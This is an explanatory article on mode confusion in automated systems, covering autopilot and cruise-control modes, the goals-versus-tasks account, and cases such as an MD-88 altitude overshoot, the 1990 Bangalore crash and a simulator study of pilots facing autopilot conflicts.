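# Mode confusion: when an operator's goals and the automation's tasks no longer match

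## Goals, tasks and modes

Mode confusion occurs when someone hands part of a job to a machine that can work in several ways, called modes, and relies on it as though it were in one mode while it is in another. Most of the research concerns airliners, but mode confusion also affects drivers, ship's officers and people using software. Training does not rule it out. Singapore's civil aviation authority, CAAS, credits automation with a sustained improvement in airline safety, but warns in *AC 121-2-6(Rev 0)* (2018), a circular to airlines, that crews can lose track of which mode their aircraft is in.

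Researchers disagree about what exactly goes wrong in mode confusion. Their disagreement depends on a few distinctions, mainly the one between what the operator wants and what the machine is doing about it.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call the arrangement between operator and machine supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compares it to the relation between an office supervisor and her staff. The supervisor gives general directives, and the staff work out the detailed actions and summarize the results for her. The relation is much the same when a computer replaces the staff.

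In the strict sense of supervisory control, one or more operators set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and read the information it returns. The computer itself closes the control loop by measuring the process through sensors, acting on it and measuring again. Sheridan and Hennessy also allowed a broader sense, which includes computers that turn a command into detailed actions without feedback on the result. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of computer she is using, because she sees and acts through it either way.

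The operator's own work runs in a cycle. She plans, instructs the computer, monitors how it carries out the instructions, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the outcome for the next round. Monitoring includes small adjustments to set points, the target values that the automation holds. The cycle can be very simple, as when an elevator operator sees a late passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, overriding one automatic mode with another. It is more complicated on an airliner, and Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that the supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of every event in it at once. She shouldn't have to be, since much of the benefit of automation is relief from constant attention, but that relief also lets changes go unnoticed.

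### What the operator wants and what the machine does

A driver on a highway sets the cruise control to 60 miles an hour and keeps steering. Her goals, the conditions she wants to reach or maintain, are to travel at 60 and stay in her lane. Tasks are the work that achieves these goals. The cruise control adjusts the engine to hold the speed, and the driver turns the wheel. When she presses the "set" button, she delegates the speed task, which means she gives it to the automation and relies on the automation to meet the speed goal, though she remains responsible for the outcome.

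*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) makes the same distinction for software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. A goal is a target state, and a task is an executable procedure. Having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400 is a goal, while searching for flights, applying a coupon and checking out are tasks that may achieve it. A program can complete all of these tasks and still miss the goal, for example by buying a ticket for $450.

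Goals also have levels. Sheridan and Hennessy described control as layered, with the reasons for a decision one level up and the resources for carrying it out one level down. The driver wants to go 60 because she wants to be home by six without a speeding fine, while for the engine controller 60 is simply the target. "Hold 60" can therefore look like a goal or a task, depending on the level from which it is viewed. The terms stay consistent if "goal" always means something the operator wants and "task" always means something that she or the automation does to achieve it.

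A mode is a state of the automation, and it fixes two things: which tasks the automation does, and how it interprets the operator's inputs. With the cruise control off, lifting a foot from the accelerator slows the car down. With the cruise control engaged at 60, a driver who has pushed the car up to 70 and lifts her foot gets a car that slows to 60 and stays there. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, a paper on modes in everyday products, distinguished five combinations of machine and driver in an ordinary cruise control:

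- the system is off and the driver controls the speed;
- the system is on, but the driver still controls the speed;
- the system has a speed in memory, but the driver has touched the brake and has control again;
- the system is engaged, but the driver's foot on the accelerator overrides it;
- the system holds the speed and the driver's foot is idle.

Beggs, Tucker and Wang (2024), in *On human-centred security*, defined a mode differently, as a part of a system that has its own objectives and the means to evaluate its performance against them and transfer to another mode if necessary. This definition suits their subject, the design of security systems. It is less useful for mode confusion because it places the objectives inside the system, while mode confusion starts when the machine's work no longer matches the operator's goals.

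### What an autopilot does

The autopilot in most small aircraft controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the bank that turns the aircraft). *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that the autopilot can hold a heading and an altitude by itself, or fly a programmed course or an approach to a runway when the pilot couples it to the navigation system. Airliners also have an autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, and a flight management system, a computer that the crew can program to guide the aircraft from takeoff through landing.

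The vertical modes govern climb and descent. Pitch and thrust each affect both airspeed and rate of climb, and the mode determines which one controls which target. In vertical speed mode, according to the aircraft manual *TM 1-1510-225-10*, the system commands whatever pitch keeps the aircraft climbing or descending at the selected rate. Thrust then controls airspeed. In the "open descent" mode of the Airbus A320, the engines go to idle, pitch controls airspeed, and the aircraft descends at whatever rate is needed to hold that speed.

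Suppose a pilot is climbing and wants to level off at 5,000 feet. She dials 5,000 into the altitude selector and picks a mode for the climb, say vertical speed. In the system that *TM 1-1510-225-10* describes, vertical speed is now active, meaning it is flying the aircraft, and altitude select is armed, meaning it will take over when a certain condition is met. This happens somewhat short of 5,000 feet. The system then switches from vertical speed to altitude capture and gradually flattens the climb. At 5,000 feet, it switches from altitude capture to altitude hold. The active mode has changed twice without further instructions from the pilot.

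She can follow all this on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations on the main flight display. On the business jets covered by Bombardier's crew manual *Automatic Flight Control System* (2005), the strip sits above the artificial horizon, with the lateral modes on the left, the autopilot status in the centre and the vertical modes on the right. In Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*, armed modes are white and active modes are green. When an armed mode becomes active by itself, its label moves to the active field and appears in inverse green and black for ten seconds. A pilot who is on a radio call for those ten seconds can still read the new mode afterwards, but will miss the highlight that marked the change.

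### How a mode changes

On early automated systems, a mode changed only when the operator changed it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA on airline pilots and their automation, described later systems that can also change modes on their own. A pilot can still change the mode by pressing a button, but it may also change when the aircraft reaches a preset target, as in altitude capture, or when a protection function switches modes to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration.

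Losing an input can have the same effect. According to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005), some aircraft switch from approach mode to vertical speed mode when they lose the radio signal that guides them to the runway, and keep the same rate of descent. This is meant to have the aircraft in the right place when the signal returns. If it doesn't return, the aircraft keeps descending at that rate until the crew intervenes or it hits the ground.

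An indirect mode change is any mode change that the operator did not explicitly command. The least obvious ones are side effects of an input made for another reason. On the MD-80 airliner, one mode for changing altitude would level the aircraft off at the selected altitude, but vertical speed mode would not. When pilots adjusted their rate of climb to make the level-off smoother, they put the aircraft into vertical speed mode, which erased the selected altitude. Aviation Today reports that a number of crews overshot their altitudes for this reason when the MD-80 first entered service. It made no sense to pilots that changing the rate should erase the altitude, though an engineer can defend the design because a mode that holds a constant rate does not logically need an altitude target.

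According to Sarter and Woods, the A320 could enter open descent mode in at least three ways. The pilot could select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while the aircraft was in EXPEDITE mode. The pilot could also trigger it just by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. This third route contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The engines were at idle, and the crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact.

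### From text editors to cockpits

The idea of a mode error comes from simpler machines. In a text editor such as vi, a letter key types the letter in one mode and carries out a command in another, so a writer who has lost track of the mode can delete text while trying to add some. Sarter and Woods traced the concept to the psychologist Donald Norman, who classified slips of action in 1981 and later worked with Clayton Lewis on errors people make with computers. Norman said people make more errors when they have to do the same thing differently in different modes.

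Andre and Degani's example is a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer presses the "VCR" button and starts a film. When the telephone rings, she presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in VCR mode, where the mute button has no effect. She would have to press "TV" first. The buttons do not stay down and the remote has no display, so she can only tell the current mode by remembering which mode button she pressed last.

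The remote and the text editor both sit idle until someone presses a key, and a wrong belief about their mode does no harm until the user acts on it. That is why Sarter and Woods found the older concept too narrow for the cockpit. A flight management system carries out long sequences of tasks by itself. A wrong setting may have no visible result for a long time, and the pilot can then go wrong by doing nothing, that is, by failing to step in. So they set beside mode error the notion of mode awareness, the operator's ability to track what the automation is doing and to anticipate what it will do next. Earl Wiener, another researcher of cockpit automation, liked to say that the commonest questions on a highly automated flight deck were what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a further question, and a version of it became the title of their 1995 article, *How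 in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

### Mode error, mode confusion, automation surprise

Authors use these terms differently. Mode error is the most clearly defined, as an action that would be right in the mode the operator assumes but is wrong in the actual mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint breakdown of human and machine, since it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Mode confusion is a looser term. The Aviation Today article uses it for the condition behind the pilot's question "What's it doing now?" and, in one place, for a cause of mode errors. Andre and Degani called "automation surprises" an ill-defined phrase, though they used both "mode error" and "mode confusion" for the same incident.

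The incident helps tell the terms apart. Degani was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the cruise control. The car had no indicator to remind him. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill, and ended in a curve into a busy intersection. He lifted his foot, expecting to glide down the slope and take the curve at low speed. Just below 40, the cruise control cut in with a jolt and he lost control of the car, but the intersection was empty at the time.

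In this example, Degani was in mode confusion while he drove as if the cruise control were off, although it was engaged. His mode error was to lift his foot and count on the car to slow down. The jolt was the automation surprise, which occurs when the automation does something the operator did not expect. One can occur without the others. If Degani had touched the brake at the start of the ramp, he would have disengaged the cruise control and might never have known that he was confused. An operator can also be surprised when the automation does nothing. Sarter and Woods watched pilots enter a new target without activating a mode that would fly to it, and then wonder why the aircraft did not respond.

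### Three accounts of what goes wrong

Researchers have given three accounts of mode confusion, which explain Degani's exit ramp incident differently. The first compares the operator's goals with the automation's tasks. Every task the automation is doing should serve a goal the operator currently has, and every goal the operator relies on the automation for should have a task that serves it. On this account, the arrangement became unsound as soon as Degani's goal changed, because the car was holding 40 miles an hour and he no longer wanted that speed. The second account concerns awareness. Degani had lost track of the state of the machine, so the mode he believed the car was in differed from its actual mode. The third concerns his mental model, which he used to predict the car's behaviour. He expected the car to glide, but it accelerated. Proponents of this account examine whether an operator's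 model, together with what the machine displays, is good enough to predict what the machine will do. They have listed design features that make prediction fail, including indirect mode changes.

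## Mode confusion as a mismatch between goals and tasks

A driver who sets her cruise control to 60 can stop watching the speedometer as long as she still wants to go 60 and the car is still holding that speed. If she changes her mind or the cruise control drops out, her goal and the car's task no longer match, even if the drive doesn't feel different yet. On the goals-and-tasks account, mode confusion is a mismatch of this kind that the operator has not noticed.

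### Two consistency requirements

The account's two requirements can be written in set notation. Let *G* be the goals the operator has at a given moment. Let *D* be the goals she relies on the automation for, which are a subset of *G*, and let *T* be the tasks the automation is doing. Write *S*(*t*, *g*) for "task *t* serves goal *g*". With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the requirements are:

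1. Every task the automation is doing serves a goal the operator now has: ∀*t* ∈ *T* ∃*g* ∈ *G*: *S*(*t*, *g*)
2. For every goal the operator relies on the automation for, the automation is now doing a task that serves it: ∀*g* ∈ *D* ∃*t* ∈ *T*: *S*(*t*, *g*)

The two requirements use different sets of goals because operators pursue some goals themselves. The driver steers, so staying in her lane is in *G* but not in *D*, and the cruise control doesn't break the second requirement by failing to steer. The first requirement uses the larger set, *G*, so a task can satisfy it even if nobody asked for the task. For example, headlights that come on by themselves at dusk are consistent with the driver's goals if she wants to see the road.

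The word "serves" is the hardest part to define. A task serves a goal if doing the task as designed, in the present circumstances, achieves or maintains the goal. "As designed" excludes malfunctions, since an engine failure during a climb isn't mode confusion. "In the present circumstances" is needed because a task can stop serving a goal without changing. Climbing at 2,000 feet a minute serves the goal of being at 5,000 feet until the aircraft gets there, and works against that goal afterward. Some goals need several tasks running at once.

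An armed mode also counts as a task. While altitude select is armed, the autopilot compares the aircraft's altitude with the selected altitude throughout the climb, and the pilot relies on it to do so.

Formal studies of autopilots have similarly distinguished the task from the operator's understanding of it. *Pilot autopilot interaction* treats the interface, the user's model of the machine and the task as separate elements and looks for discrepancies among them. This separation allows for the possibility that a pilot understands her autopilot well while it performs the wrong task.

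### What breaks the requirements

Either side can upset the match between goals and tasks. The automation can do it in four ways and the operator in two:

- The automation cancels a task that the operator still relies on. On the MD-80, adjusting the rate of climb could erase the selected altitude.
- The automation replaces a task or changes its target. This can break both requirements at once, as when an aircraft loses the radio signal on an approach and carries on down at a fixed rate.
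- The automation passes a task back to the operator, for example when an autopilot disconnects. If she does not take the task up, nobody is doing it.
- The automation starts a task that the operator did not request and that serves none of her goals.
- The operator drops or changes a goal but leaves the task running, as Degani did when he sped up to 60 with his cruise control still set to 40.
- The operator relies on the automation for a goal without having given it a task. The pilots whom Sarter and Woods saw enter a new target, without activating a mode that would fly to it, were in this position from the start.

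An unwanted task eventually does something the operator can notice, such as causing the jolt on Degani's exit ramp, but nothing draws her attention to a missing task until the moment when it should have had an effect.

It also matters who starts and ends the automation's work. In *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, a study of adaptive cruise control, Goodrich and Boer (2003) called a system "task automation" if the operator chooses to delegate to it, and "response automation" if it starts itself for safety or efficiency. Ordinary cruise control is task automation, while a system that intervenes to avoid a collision is response automation. Some automation runs until the operator stops it, and some stops by itself. Goodrich and Boer wanted automation that stops by itself to make its limits known and indicate clearly when it has stopped. Otherwise the operator goes on relying on a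 task that has ended. If the operator alone can start and stop the automation, she can in principle keep track by remembering what she did, but people forget easily, as Degani's ten miles at 60 show.

Notices from the machine can't cover every mismatch between goals and tasks. An autopilot can announce that it has cancelled a task, but the pilot has to tell it when she changes her mind. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes requirements that a robot notify its operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations and that users be able to enter their priorities and any changes to them. Touching the brake is a crude way for a driver to enter such a change, since the cruise control then stops holding a speed she no longer wants.

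### Why noticing matters

A requirement can be broken without mode confusion. Suppose an autopilot disconnects in the climb with a loud alarm. None of the goals the pilot had delegated to it now has a task. She can take the controls and fly the climb herself, which moves those goals out of *D*. She can press the button to re-engage the autopilot, which puts the tasks back into *T*. She might also decide that she no longer needs to climb. Any of these restores consistency within seconds.

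If she doesn't notice, she does none of them. She keeps relying on the autopilot, which means she isn't checking very closely. The mismatch then lasts until something reveals it.

*Altitude deviations*, a study of ten pilot reports of errors in altitude changes, applies the same reasoning to the whole cockpit. It describes the pilots and their equipment as an error-tolerant system, one that can detect and correct its own errors. In such a system, an altitude deviation occurs only when a person or machine makes an error and nobody catches it in time.

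The operator needs to notice the lost or unwanted task, and the name of a mode may not be enough for that. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show how the automation functions in the current mode, what goals the mode has and under what conditions it will change. The "goals" of a mode are what this report calls its tasks and their targets. A pilot who can see them can compare them with what she wants.

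A mismatch and the operator's unawareness of it play different roles in mode confusion. The mismatch lasts because she doesn't notice it, and it is the reason her unawareness does harm. This answers a possible objection that, if a mismatch counts as confusion only when the operator is unaware of it, the unawareness may be the real problem. An MD-88 flight shows the roles of both the mismatch and the unawareness.

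### An MD-88 climbs through 5,000 feet

In a NASA study, twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Observers recorded five altitude deviations, and Palmer published an account of one in 1995 as "Oops, it didn't arm". In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) repeated the account with slight changes of wording and used it to test a method of comparing machines with mental models.

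The crew had broken off an approach and levelled at 2,100 feet. Air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain dialled 5,000 into the altitude window, which armed the altitude capture. He set the autopilot to vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet a minute and the autothrottle to 256 knots.

As the aircraft climbed past 4,000 feet, the pilot pressed the button for IAS (indicated airspeed), a mode in which the aircraft climbs at whatever rate keeps its airspeed at the selected value. The altitude capture was still armed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to begin levelling off. The autopilot switched to ALT CAP mode and disarmed the capture, which was no longer needed because the level-off had started.

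A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which switched the autopilot from ALT CAP back to vertical speed mode. Because the capture was no longer armed, the autopilot would not stop the climb. As the aircraft passed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet while an altitude warning sounded repeatedly.

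The table below follows the vertical path and leaves out the speed.

| Moment | What the captain relies on the autopilot for | What the autopilot is doing | Does every task serve a goal? | Does every delegated goal have a task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving 2,100 feet | Climbing to 5,000 feet and levelling off there | Climbing at about 2,000 feet a minute, capture armed | Yes | Yes |
| Passing 4,000 feet, captain presses IAS | The same | Climbing at the rate that holds the airspeed, capture armed | Yes | Yes |
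| Three seconds later | The same | Levelling off for 5,000 feet, nothing armed | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth of a second later, captain turns the wheel | The same | Climbing at about 4,000 feet a minute, nothing armed | Yes, for the moment | No, nothing will level the aircraft |
| Passing 5,000 feet | Levelling off at 5,000 feet | Still climbing | No, he no longer wants to climb | No |
| Captain presses altitude hold | Stopping the climb | Levelling off at about 5,500 feet | Yes | Yes |

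In the last row, the captain is no longer confused because he knows the aircraft is 500 feet too high, but he still has to correct the error.

The turn of the wheel was the decisive moment, though nothing looked wrong when it happened. The aircraft was a little under 1,000 feet below its target and climbing, as the captain wanted. At 4,000 feet a minute, it would cover that distance in about fifteen seconds. For most of that time, the aircraft's movement would match the captain's wishes, even though the automation no longer had the task of levelling off.

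His remark is also inaccurate, because the capture did arm. He thought he had never delegated the level-off, but he had delegated it and then cancelled it with an input meant to do something else. According to Rushby, the only indication that the autopilot had entered the vulnerable state was that one window of the mode display changed from "ALT" to blank.

A list of the steps in *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event* suggests why the captain missed the mode change. He looks at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the mode display, then reaches for the wheel, and the autopilot changes mode while he is reaching. By this account, he read the right display correctly, but the reading was out of date by the time he touched the wheel. He could still have looked again in the seconds that followed.

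According to the same list, he wanted a less abrupt level-off. That is plausible but hard to confirm from the numbers. He dialled in about 4,000 feet a minute, twice the rate he had chosen at the start, and Rushby's version includes neither a motive nor the aircraft's climb rate in IAS mode. The analysis doesn't depend on his motive for using the wheel, because he still wanted to stop at 5,000 feet.

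The case also refines Aviation Today's simpler description of the MD-80, in which vertical speed mode would not level the aircraft off at all. In Rushby's description, the aircraft levels off normally in that mode as long as the capture is armed. The problem occurs only when the pilot selects another mode for the climb after the autopilot has begun the capture. If the pilot had turned the wheel four seconds earlier, the rate of climb would have changed and the aircraft would still have leveled off.

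The goals-and-tasks account and the account based on awareness can classify the same case differently. Suppose the captain had pressed IAS, forgotten doing so, and still thought the aircraft was in vertical speed mode with the capture armed. He would have been wrong about the mode, but the aircraft would still have stopped at 5,000 feet. Both requirements hold with respect to the altitude, so he is not in mode confusion on the goals-and-tasks account. He is in mode confusion on the awareness account, which defines it as a false belief about the mode.

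### Conflicts as dead ends in a Petri net

Rushby's method needs an assumption about what the pilot believes. *What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2012) analyses the same flight without that assumption. It treats the pilot and the autopilot as two agents that can both act on the aircraft, and models only what each did and could do next.

They defined a conflict as two actions that tend to take the system to different states, where the difference matters for safety or for the mission. They found three sources of conflict:

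- The agents compete for a resource. One needs thrust for a climb and the other needs it for a turn, and there isn't enough for both.
- Their goals contradict each other. The aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent wants to climb to 6,000 while the other wants to descend to 2,000.
- Their information differs. Both want to be at 5,000 feet, but one takes the current altitude to be 6,000 and the other takes it to be 4,000.

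Pizziol and colleagues classify the MD-88 case as one of differing information, which implies that the goals themselves were in harmony. This is compatible with the goals-and-tasks account, which doesn't require the autopilot to have a contrary goal. The autopilot had no goal of going above 5,000 feet, but its task had no upper limit, and the captain's goal required one. In a later paper, the same three authors came closer to this view, finding that in all their cases the autopilot's behaviour interferes with the pilot's goal for the flight path.

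They use Petri nets, which are diagrams made up of places and transitions. A place stands for a condition, such as "capture armed", and a token in the place means the condition is true. A transition can fire only if the places leading into it hold enough tokens and the event attached to it occurs. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts tokens into the places that follow.

In the net for the MD-88, setting the target altitude moves a token from "capture not armed" to "capture armed". When the aircraft nears the target, an autopilot transition removes the tokens from "capture armed" and "IAS" and puts one in "Alt Cap". The captain then turns the wheel, which moves that token to "vertical speed". The event that should lead to altitude hold occurs at 5,000 feet, but it has no effect because the step requires a token in either "capture armed" or "Alt Cap", and both are empty. The autopilot's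 side of the net is now deadlocked, which Pizziol and colleagues took as the formal mark of a conflict.

The deadlock corresponds to the "No" in the fourth row of the table: the captain is counting on a step that can no longer happen. However, the net does not include his goals, and a step that nobody was counting on could be blocked in the same way. An analyst still needs to know what the operator wants to determine which blocked steps matter.

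The other case arose by chance in July 2011, when Onera, the French aerospace research centre, was testing the mission planner of a small unmanned helicopter called Ressac. The helicopter was to fly to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma, in that order. During the first leg it began to rain, and a safety pilot took over using a switch that cut out the automation. The planning software could not detect the switch's position.

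While trying to land, the safety pilot happened to fly over waypoint alpha. The software registered it as reached and moved on to the second leg. The human operators' procedure had stopped when the safety pilot took over, so the message that should have updated it had no effect. When the rain ended, the team switched the automation back on and expected the helicopter to head for alpha, but it flew towards beta. About a dozen other people were working on the test, and according to Pizziol and colleagues, none of the team interpreted the behaviour correctly. They took it for a failure and began to panic.

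The software changed its task while the safety pilot was flying by hand. The operators had delegated no goals to it at that point, so no delegated goal lacked a matching task. The mismatch became a problem for them only when they handed the flight back to the software. An operator who resumes automation after an interruption is delegating again, and the machine's task may have changed in the meantime.

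Both cases include what Pizziol and colleagues called a hidden transition, a change that one agent makes and the other can't see. A computer can find such conflicts by searching for transitions that will never fire, and the search doesn't depend on what the transitions mean. Pizziol and colleagues thought it hardly possible to search instead for states in which the pilot's information differs from the autopilot's state, because someone would have to list every inconsistency in advance.

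### A test with ten pilots

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested whether the dead ends in such a net cause trouble for real pilots. They designed an autopilot with features from several existing ones and modelled it as a Petri net. They found three automatic transitions that were certain to cause a deadlock, and included all three in one flight.

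In the first situation, air traffic control tells the pilot to level off at once because of another aircraft 600 feet above. The speed comes within 5 knots of the limit, and the autopilot replaces the level-off with a climb at 1,000 feet a minute to slow the aircraft down. In the second, near the end of a climb to 11,000 feet, a jet stream briefly pushes the aircraft over its maximum speed. The autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft keeps climbing. In the third, the pilot is descending and accelerating on instructions from the ground when the speed again approaches the limit. The autopilot would climb, but the selected altitude is below the aircraft, and this conflict makes it level off.

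The ten pilots had between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience and were unusually well prepared. Pizziol and colleagues told them they would face abnormal situations and explained each one in a 20-minute tutorial. The pilots had to recall the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice before an hour of simulator training, during which they had to explain the critical behaviours and recover from them. They repeated the logic once more before the 15-minute test flight.

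| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Corrected it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed when it should have levelled off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected before levelling off at 11,000 feet | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when it should have descended | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The paper's text differs from its tables by one pilot in two places. According to the text, eight of the nine pilots in the first situation noticed nothing, and everyone noticed the third. The number of successful corrections is the same either way.

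The first situation is a clear case of mode confusion. The pilots relied on the autopilot to stay level, but it was doing something else, and most of them didn't know. They said afterwards that they had been busy entering instructions from air traffic control. The one pilot who avoided the conflict had anticipated it and reduced his speed.

In the second situation, the pilots were watching the altimeter because the aircraft was close to its target, so they noticed the lost task by checking the goal directly. Half of them still took 18 seconds or longer to take a relevant action, although they only had to press the autopilot button.

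In the third situation, nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, yet nearly all failed to correct it, so a change can last even when operators notice a problem. Only one pilot said he had understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others believed it had failed. To take a goal back or delegate it again, the operator has to notice the problem and also know which task the automation has stopped performing and how to restore it, or else know that she should stop relying on the automation and fly by hand.

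The experiment is a fairly weak test of the Petri net method. All three situations came from transitions that the model had flagged, and Pizziol and colleagues chose none that it classed as harmless for comparison. The results therefore can't show that the model separates dangerous transitions from safe ones. The standard for success was also low, since they would have counted the hypothesis as confirmed if some of the pilots had failed to solve a conflict. They acknowledged that their pilots flew light aircraft and had less experience of automation than airline crews, that the situations always came in the same order, and that the method may miss conflicts. The net also made no distinction between the three situations, although the pilots corrected one far more often than the other two. The experiment gives stronger evidence that trained people lose track of what an autopilot is doing for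 them, because these pilots had recited its logic only minutes before.

### Whether disagreement comes before confusion

Trautman (2017), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argued that disagreement between operator and machine "logically precedes mode confusion". He reasoned that a pilot who agreed with what the autopilot was doing would not be confused.

His subject is shared control, in which a machine combines its own commands with those of a person. The common method is to take a weighted average:

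*u* = *K*ₕ*u*ₕ + *K*ᵣ*u*ᵣ

Here *u*ₕ is the person's command, *u*ᵣ is the machine's, and the two *K*s are the weights. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, the average can go straight into it. Switching between pilot and autopilot, as aircraft do, is the special case in which one of them gets all the weight. Trautman proposed that the machine should instead look for the most probable joint course of the person, the machine and their surroundings. It could then take its own second-best route if that suited the person better. He asked whether reducing needless disagreement in this way might also reduce mode confusion, but reported no experiment on it.

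His argument fails if the two parties' disagreement is only about what the machine is doing now. Between the turn of the wheel and 5,000 feet, the MD-88 captain agreed with what the autopilot was doing, because it was climbing and he wanted to climb. Degani likewise agreed with what his car was doing during his ten miles at 60. The argument holds in both cases if the disagreement includes what the machine is set to do later. But then it restates the goals-and-tasks account, in which a task without a goal, or a delegated goal without a task, comes first and the confusion follows.

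A mismatch between the operator's goal and the automation's task is not mode confusion if the operator knows about it. A driver who knowingly overrides her cruise control to pass a truck wants to go faster than the set speed, but she is not confused.

Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, tried to measure conflict between people and automation as a distance, comparing what the two observe, how they interpret it and what they do. The severity of a conflict is *e*ᵈ − 1, where *d* is the distance, so at a distance of zero there is no conflict and no risk. For the MD-88 just after the captain turned the wheel, the distances in observation and action would both be close to zero, because the captain and the autopilot had the same altitude to go by and both were climbing. Only the difference in interpretation would register, and Wen considered that quite difficult to measure because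 so little is known about how people interpret what they see. A measure that leaves out goals has trouble detecting a missing task before its effects appear.

### When the automation is right to disobey

Some functions are meant to act against what the operator wants at the moment. If a pilot lets the aircraft get too fast, a protection function may raise the nose even though she has asked for level flight. Because this may save her life, it would be odd to call it a consistency defect.

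Operators have standing goals as well as momentary ones. The pilot wants to be level at 1,200 feet, and she also wants the aircraft to stay within its speed limits, even if she isn't thinking about them. That standing goal belongs in *G*, so a climb that slows the aircraft down serves one of her goals.

An operator's input is also different from her goal. In one of Trautman's thought experiments, a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly believes the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. Trautman's method of shared control, which is meant to maximise agreement, ignores the input because it would take the car into oncoming traffic. Ignoring the input serves the driver's goal of avoiding a crash.

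With this reply, the first requirement rules out very little if *G* includes every wish the operator has to be safe, because designers can describe almost any intervention as serving such a wish. It rules out more if the goal has to be one the operator actually has and the task has to serve it in the actual circumstances. The second condition excludes interventions that respond to a danger that doesn't exist, like those in the Boeing 737 Max crashes, where, as Wen recounts, a sensor fault activated a system that pushed the aircraft into a dive.

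A protection can also be wrong for the circumstances because the operator has information that the machine lacks. Trautman imagines a robot in a hallway full of people waiting for an elevator. The operator hears that the elevator is coming, knows the crowd will clear, and tells the robot to go straight ahead. A collision safeguard overrides the command and sends the robot along the wall, where it gets caught between the crowd and the elevator.

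A protection that serves one standing goal can leave another goal without a task. In the first situation of the simulator test, the climb kept the aircraft below its speed limit but took it towards the traffic overhead. Every task served a goal, but no task served the goal of staying level, which the pilots still relied on the autopilot to achieve. Whether the protection was right to act is a separate question from whether the pilot can still rely on the automation for her other goals.

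Designers can't always avoid this mismatch. Pizziol and colleagues point out that every existing autopilot disconnects in an overspeed, because no control law can fly an aircraft outside the range of speeds it is built for. The pilot then needs to know immediately that she is in control again. In their simulated autopilot, the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm because the system could not sound both at once, so the pilots got no warning that nobody was controlling the altitude.

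## Mode confusion as a loss of awareness of what the automation is doing

A pilot whose autopilot has disconnected without a warning could fix the problem by pressing a button, but she doesn't because she doesn't know the autopilot has disconnected. On the awareness account, this ignorance is the mode confusion. The operator has lost track of which mode the automation is in, what it is doing, or what it will do next. Whether the automation's work still suits her goals affects how much harm follows, but she is confused either way.

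### The price of flexibility

In their 1995 article, Sarter and Woods argued that flexible automation burdens its operators. A flight management system offers at least five ways of changing altitude, each better suited to some circumstances than others. Manufacturers usually present this choice as a benefit, but it also requires the pilot to know what each method does, pick one, switch smoothly between them, and remember which is active. Most of this work falls in the climb and the descent, when the pilot is already busiest. Wiener used the term "clumsy" for automation that helps most when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot.

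Early automation was easier to follow. According to Sarter and Woods, it had few modes, one setting for each function and a single place on the display for mode indications, and a mistake soon showed in the machine's behaviour. Later systems have several modes for the same function and spread the indications over several displays, each covering only its own subsystem. An instruction may have no visible effect until long after the pilot enters it. Designers also removed or weakened incidental cues that pilots used to have, such as throttle lever movement and engine noise.

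The displays can be ambiguous too. On one airliner, pilots use the same window to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" look almost the same on that display, although they would be hard to confuse in speech. The pilot has to check a separate indication to see which one she has selected.

Tracking the mode is even harder when the automation can change it by itself, because the pilot can no longer rely on remembering her own inputs. She has to know the conditions for each change and follow the aircraft closely enough to see when it meets them. The other pilot may also have changed something, since many systems accept an input from one crew member without the other's agreement.

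This is also why Sarter and Woods expected more errors of omission, in which the pilot fails to step in. She has done nothing that might prompt her to check, and the longer the automation works unaided, the more chances she has to make this error.

### Knowing when to look

A pilot can't watch the mode display all the time, and Sarter and Woods didn't think she needed to, since little changes during long stretches of a flight. But she does need to predict when a change is due and look at the right indication then, so they included anticipation in mode awareness.

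A pilot who doesn't expect a mode change has no reason to look for one, so she doesn't find out that her expectation was wrong. Sarter and Woods explained the Bangalore crash this way. They inferred that the pilot was unaware that the aircraft was close enough to its earlier target for his new altitude selection to trigger open descent, so he may have expected no mode change and paid little attention to the display. This is a reconstruction, but it explains how an experienced crew could overlook an indication in front of them.

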